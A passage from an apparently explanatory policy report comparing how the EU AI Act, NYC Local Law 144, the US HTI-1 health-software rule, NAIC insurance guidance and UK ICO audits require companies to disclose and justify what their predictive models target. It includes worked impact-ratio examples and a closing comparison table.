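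The Omnibus also clarifies that anti-discrimination agencies can request documents through the authority that supervises AI products, for example when investigating a lender or an employer. That authority must request the documents from the developer where necessary. The Act does not require developers to publish their files, so a rejected applicant will usually not see one. Customers receive instructions that describe the system's purpose and accuracy, but these need not explain why the developer chose its target.

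Small and medium-sized companies will be able to use a simplified form for the technical file. The Omnibus requires notified bodies to accept this form but does not specify its questions. Many hiring vendors are small, so whether they have to explain their targets in any detail may depend on how the European Commission words the form.

#### When the duties begin

None of the duties described above applies yet. The rules for credit and hiring systems were due to start on August 2, 2026, but a few days earlier the Omnibus postponed them to December 2, 2027. The rules for medical devices now start on August 2, 2028. The EU says it delayed the rules because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, describes the delay as significant.

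Many systems will remain exempt after those dates. The rules apply to a system already on the market only if the developer significantly changes its design, and selling one unit before the deadline is enough to exempt later units of the same model. Developers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if the design hasn't changed.

This exemption could discourage developers from switching to a better target. Retraining a hiring model to predict job performance instead of recruiters' choices would probably count as a significant design change, although the Omnibus does not discuss this case. A vendor that made the change in 2028 would then have to prepare a full file, while a competitor that kept the old target would not.

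### New York City's impact ratio

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) requires employers to get a yearly independent audit of any automated tool that substantially assists or replaces people's judgment in hiring and promotion, and to post a summary of the results. The auditor compares the tool's results by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The law has been in effect since July 2023, according to a legal overview by Cunningham and Witt (2026).

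The main measure is the *impact ratio*, a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group, as in the four-fifths comparison in the Uniform Guidelines.

Suppose a vendor builds two versions of a tool, one trained to predict supervisors' ratings and the other to predict whether a new employee will stay for a year. An auditor runs both on the same 1,000 applicants.

| | Men | Women |
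|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 600 | 400 |
| Advanced by the version that predicts ratings | 120 | 60 |
| Advanced by the version that predicts staying | 120 | 60 |
| Advanced by both versions | 45 | 20 |

Each version advances 20% of the men and 15% of the women, so the impact ratio for women is 0.15 / 0.20 = 0.75. The published result would be identical, although the versions share only 65 of the 180 people each advances.

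The formula uses only each applicant's group and whether the tool advanced that person, not how well anyone performed, so an auditor can calculate it without knowing what the tool predicts. A lottery that advanced 18% of the men and 18% of the women would get a perfect ratio of 1.

If the tool produces scores, the auditor uses the *scoring rate*, the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample. Suppose 330 of the 600 men and 170 of the 400 women score above the median. The scoring rates are 55% and 42.5%, and the impact ratio is 0.77. The ratio is the same whether a high score means "likely to be rated well" or "likely to stay", as long as the same number of people from each group are in the top half. It may miss a larger gap among the highest scores, which matters if the employer interviews only the top 5%.

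Changing the target will often change the ratio, as it changed the racial gap in the simulated tax audits. The ratio can also reveal disparities that accuracy tests miss. In the invented health system at the start, it would have been 0.2. An auditor who found that ratio would have good reason to ask what the model predicted, but Local Law 144 does not require auditors to ask. It also sets no minimum ratio.

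The employer must also tell candidates which job qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. An employer could list "communication skills" in the notice without revealing that the tool learned to recognize them from recruiters' past choices. The city's regulations give a candidate's fit and likelihood of success as examples of what a tool might predict, but do not require the employer to define either one.

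#### How many employers comply

Few employers seem to have published the required information. For a 2024 study by researchers from Cornell University, Consumer Reports and the research institute Data & Society, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers may not have broken the law, because some may not use such tools and others may have decided that their tools do not influence decisions enough to be covered. But employers with poor impact ratios have a reason to decide this, so the published audits probably give too favorable a picture.

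The New York State Comptroller examined New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025. His December 2025 audit called the enforcement "ineffective", citing poor complaint handling and inaccurate compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). His staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, while the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had found one, as RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports.

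The department had particular trouble when employers disclosed neither their use of AI nor an audit. The comptroller's announcement, which the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, adds that job applicants often do not know that software has screened them. Such applicants are unlikely to complain.

The comptroller made 13 recommendations, and the department committed to adopting most of them, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* also requires a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees. Better enforcement of Local Law 144 would produce more impact ratios, but employers would still not have to disclose what their tools predict.

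### Predictive tools in health-record software

In April 2023 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) proposed that makers of electronic health-record software disclose more about the predictive tools in their products. The California Department of Justice (2023) urged HHS to finalize the proposal quickly. Its examples included the health score that used cost as a proxy for need and a University of California, San Francisco model that predicted missed appointments and led to more double-booking of disadvantaged patients.

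Both examples raise questions about the target. But when California described what greater transparency would show doctors and hospitals, it mainly discussed inputs, such as a patient's race, language and social circumstances. The ACLU researchers who audited Allegheny County's tool similarly emphasized inputs.

The department adopted the final rule, known as HTI-1, in early 2024. Since January 2025, developers of federally certified health-record software have had to provide 31 facts, called *source attributes*, about each predictive tool they supply with it. Several of these facts relate to the target.

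- **Output.** The developer must describe the value that the tool produces, and say whether it is a prediction, a classification or something else.
- **Purpose.** The developer must give the tool's intended use, users and patients.
- **Evaluation.** The developer must report tests of validity and fairness, and cite any studies of how using the tool affected outcomes such as deaths or length of stay.

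The description of the output comes closest to naming the target. If a developer describes the output as "predicted medical spending over the next 12 months," a hospital can compare that with the intended use and notice that a cost model is a doubtful way to find the sickest patients. But the developer could also write "a risk score from 0 to 100," which describes an output without explaining how the developer defined risk.

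HTI-1 does not require the developer to explain why it chose that outcome or whether it considered others. The "validity" attribute does not require this either, because the department uses the word for how accurately a tool estimates its targeted values, not for construct validity. UnitedHealth's cost model could therefore have counted as valid.

Staff at hospitals that use the software can see the attributes, but developers have to publish only a summary of how they manage risks. The rule applies whether or not a tool is a medical device, so it can cover software that FDA does not review. It covers Epic's sepsis model, for example, because Epic supplies the model with its own health-record system. A hospital that buys a risk score separately from another company may not receive the same information.

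In December 2025 the department proposed to remove the source attributes, as part of a deregulation package called HTI-5. It is unclear whether the department has adopted the proposal. Without the attributes, a hospital could still ask a vendor what its tool predicts, or require an answer in the contract. A large hospital system might succeed, but a small clinic has less bargaining power and may not know to ask.

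### What insurers tell rate reviewers

US insurance regulators ask about the target more directly. State insurance departments review car and home insurance rates, which insurers increasingly set with predictive models. In 2020 the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which represents the state regulators, prepared guidance for reviewing these models. The NAIC tells reviewers to have the insurer identify the model's target variable, and lists this among the information they need to begin a review. It also suggests asking for a sample calculation that starts with a policy's raw data.

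A sample calculation is useful because insurers can define risk as how often a customer will claim, how large each claim will be, or the total cost of claims. A model that predicts only whether someone will claim could rank drivers in the wrong order for setting prices, just as a tax agency that ranks returns by the chance of an error can miss the largest errors. A sample calculation would reveal this problem, which an AI Act answer such as "it minimizes log loss" would leave hidden.

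What a model should measure is also clearer in insurance than in hiring or health care. State laws generally prohibit rates that are excessive, inadequate or "unfairly discriminatory", and regulators usually judge unfair discrimination by whether differences in price reflect differences in expected cost. A model that predicts the cost of claims therefore predicts roughly what regulators compare prices with. A reviewer can check the insurer's target against this standard, whereas a reviewer of a hiring model would first have to decide what good performance means.

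State regulators have rejected some prediction targets for insurance pricing. Insurers can predict how likely each customer is to leave after a price increase, and charge more to those who are likely to stay. In 2015 several states, including California and Florida, told insurers that they could not use this "price optimization" to set rates. Loyalty is not a cost of insuring a customer, however accurately a model predicts it. The states did not need a new AI disclosure law because their existing rate laws specified what a price difference should reflect.

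The NAIC's guidance does not bind the states, so the questions an insurer faces depend on where it files. Some states must approve rates before they take effect, and others can review them afterwards. Under the guidance, regulators ask the insurer to describe the target but do not require it to test a different one. Public access also varies, because insurers can often keep details of their models confidential as trade secrets. The review covers only prices, so it would not cover a health insurer's score for choosing patients for extra care.

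### The UK's audits of recruitment tools

Between August 2023 and May 2024, the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, audited companies that develop or provide AI tools for finding, screening and selecting job candidates. The companies took part voluntarily, and the ICO could ask them directly about their tools' targets. It excluded tools that analyze biometric data, such as those that claim to detect emotions in video interviews.

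In November 2024 the ICO published a combined report that did not name the companies. The ICO had made 296 recommendations, and the companies accepted 97% of them in full and the rest in part. Some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics. Others inferred candidates' gender or ethnicity from their names or other details instead of asking, and some collected far more personal information than they needed.

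The auditors also examined how companies tested for accuracy and bias. The ICO told providers that performing better than chance was not enough to show that a tool treated people fairly. This is a sensible minimum, but it does not specify what the tool should predict.

The combined report does not appear to list the outcomes the tools predicted or explain why the companies chose those outcomes. The auditors could examine documents and question staff, so they may have discussed the choice in private. UK data protection law would have given them some grounds to raise it, because the law requires organizations to use personal information fairly and for a specified purpose. But an employer reading the report could not tell which vendors predict job performance and which predict recruiters' decisions.

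### What only enforcement records could show

A technical file can show that a company named its target and gave reasons for choosing it. An outsider can compare those reasons with the product's advertised purpose, or ask the company to test the model against another outcome. But the company may have written the reasons after making the choice. CarCorp could have truthfully written that people with credit scores above 500 find it easier to get a loan, while leaving out that the team turned to credit scores because it had no data on dealers' decisions.

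It is also impossible to tell from a law's wording what a regulator will accept. That would take records of how officials responded to companies' explanations, such as by asking further questions, demanding a different target, refusing a certificate or imposing a fine. No such records can exist yet under the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems in the EU. Local Law 144 lets New York City penalize an employer for a missing audit, but not for a poor target. The ICO published only combined findings.

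Insurance is probably the best place to look now, because many states publish rate filings along with letters between the insurer and the state's reviewers. A researcher could count how often reviewers questioned a target and how often the insurer then changed it. Even if reviewers rarely objected, asking about the target could still be useful, because insurers may choose more defensible targets when they expect the question. The researcher could test for this effect by comparing filings from before and after a state began asking.

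| Rule | Must the company name the target? | Must it justify the choice? | Must it test alternatives? | Who sees the answer? | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Probably, when it describes its labels and what the system optimizes for | Yes, if the target counts as a key design choice | No | Authorities on request; notified bodies for medical devices | No. December 2, 2027 for credit and hiring; August 2, 2028 for medical devices |
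| New York City Local Law 144 | No | No | No | Nobody; the public sees only impact ratios | Yes, but enforcement has been weak |
| US health-software rule (HTI-1) | Partly, when it describes the output | No | No | Staff at hospitals that use the software | Since January 2025, unless the proposed removal has taken effect |
| NAIC guidance on insurance rates | Yes, where a state asks | Not specifically, but a reviewer can ask | No | State reviewers, and sometimes the public | Available to states, but not binding |
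| UK recruitment audits | Not stated in the published report | Not stated | Not stated | The ICO; the public sees only combined findings | The audits ended in 2024; data protection law still applies |
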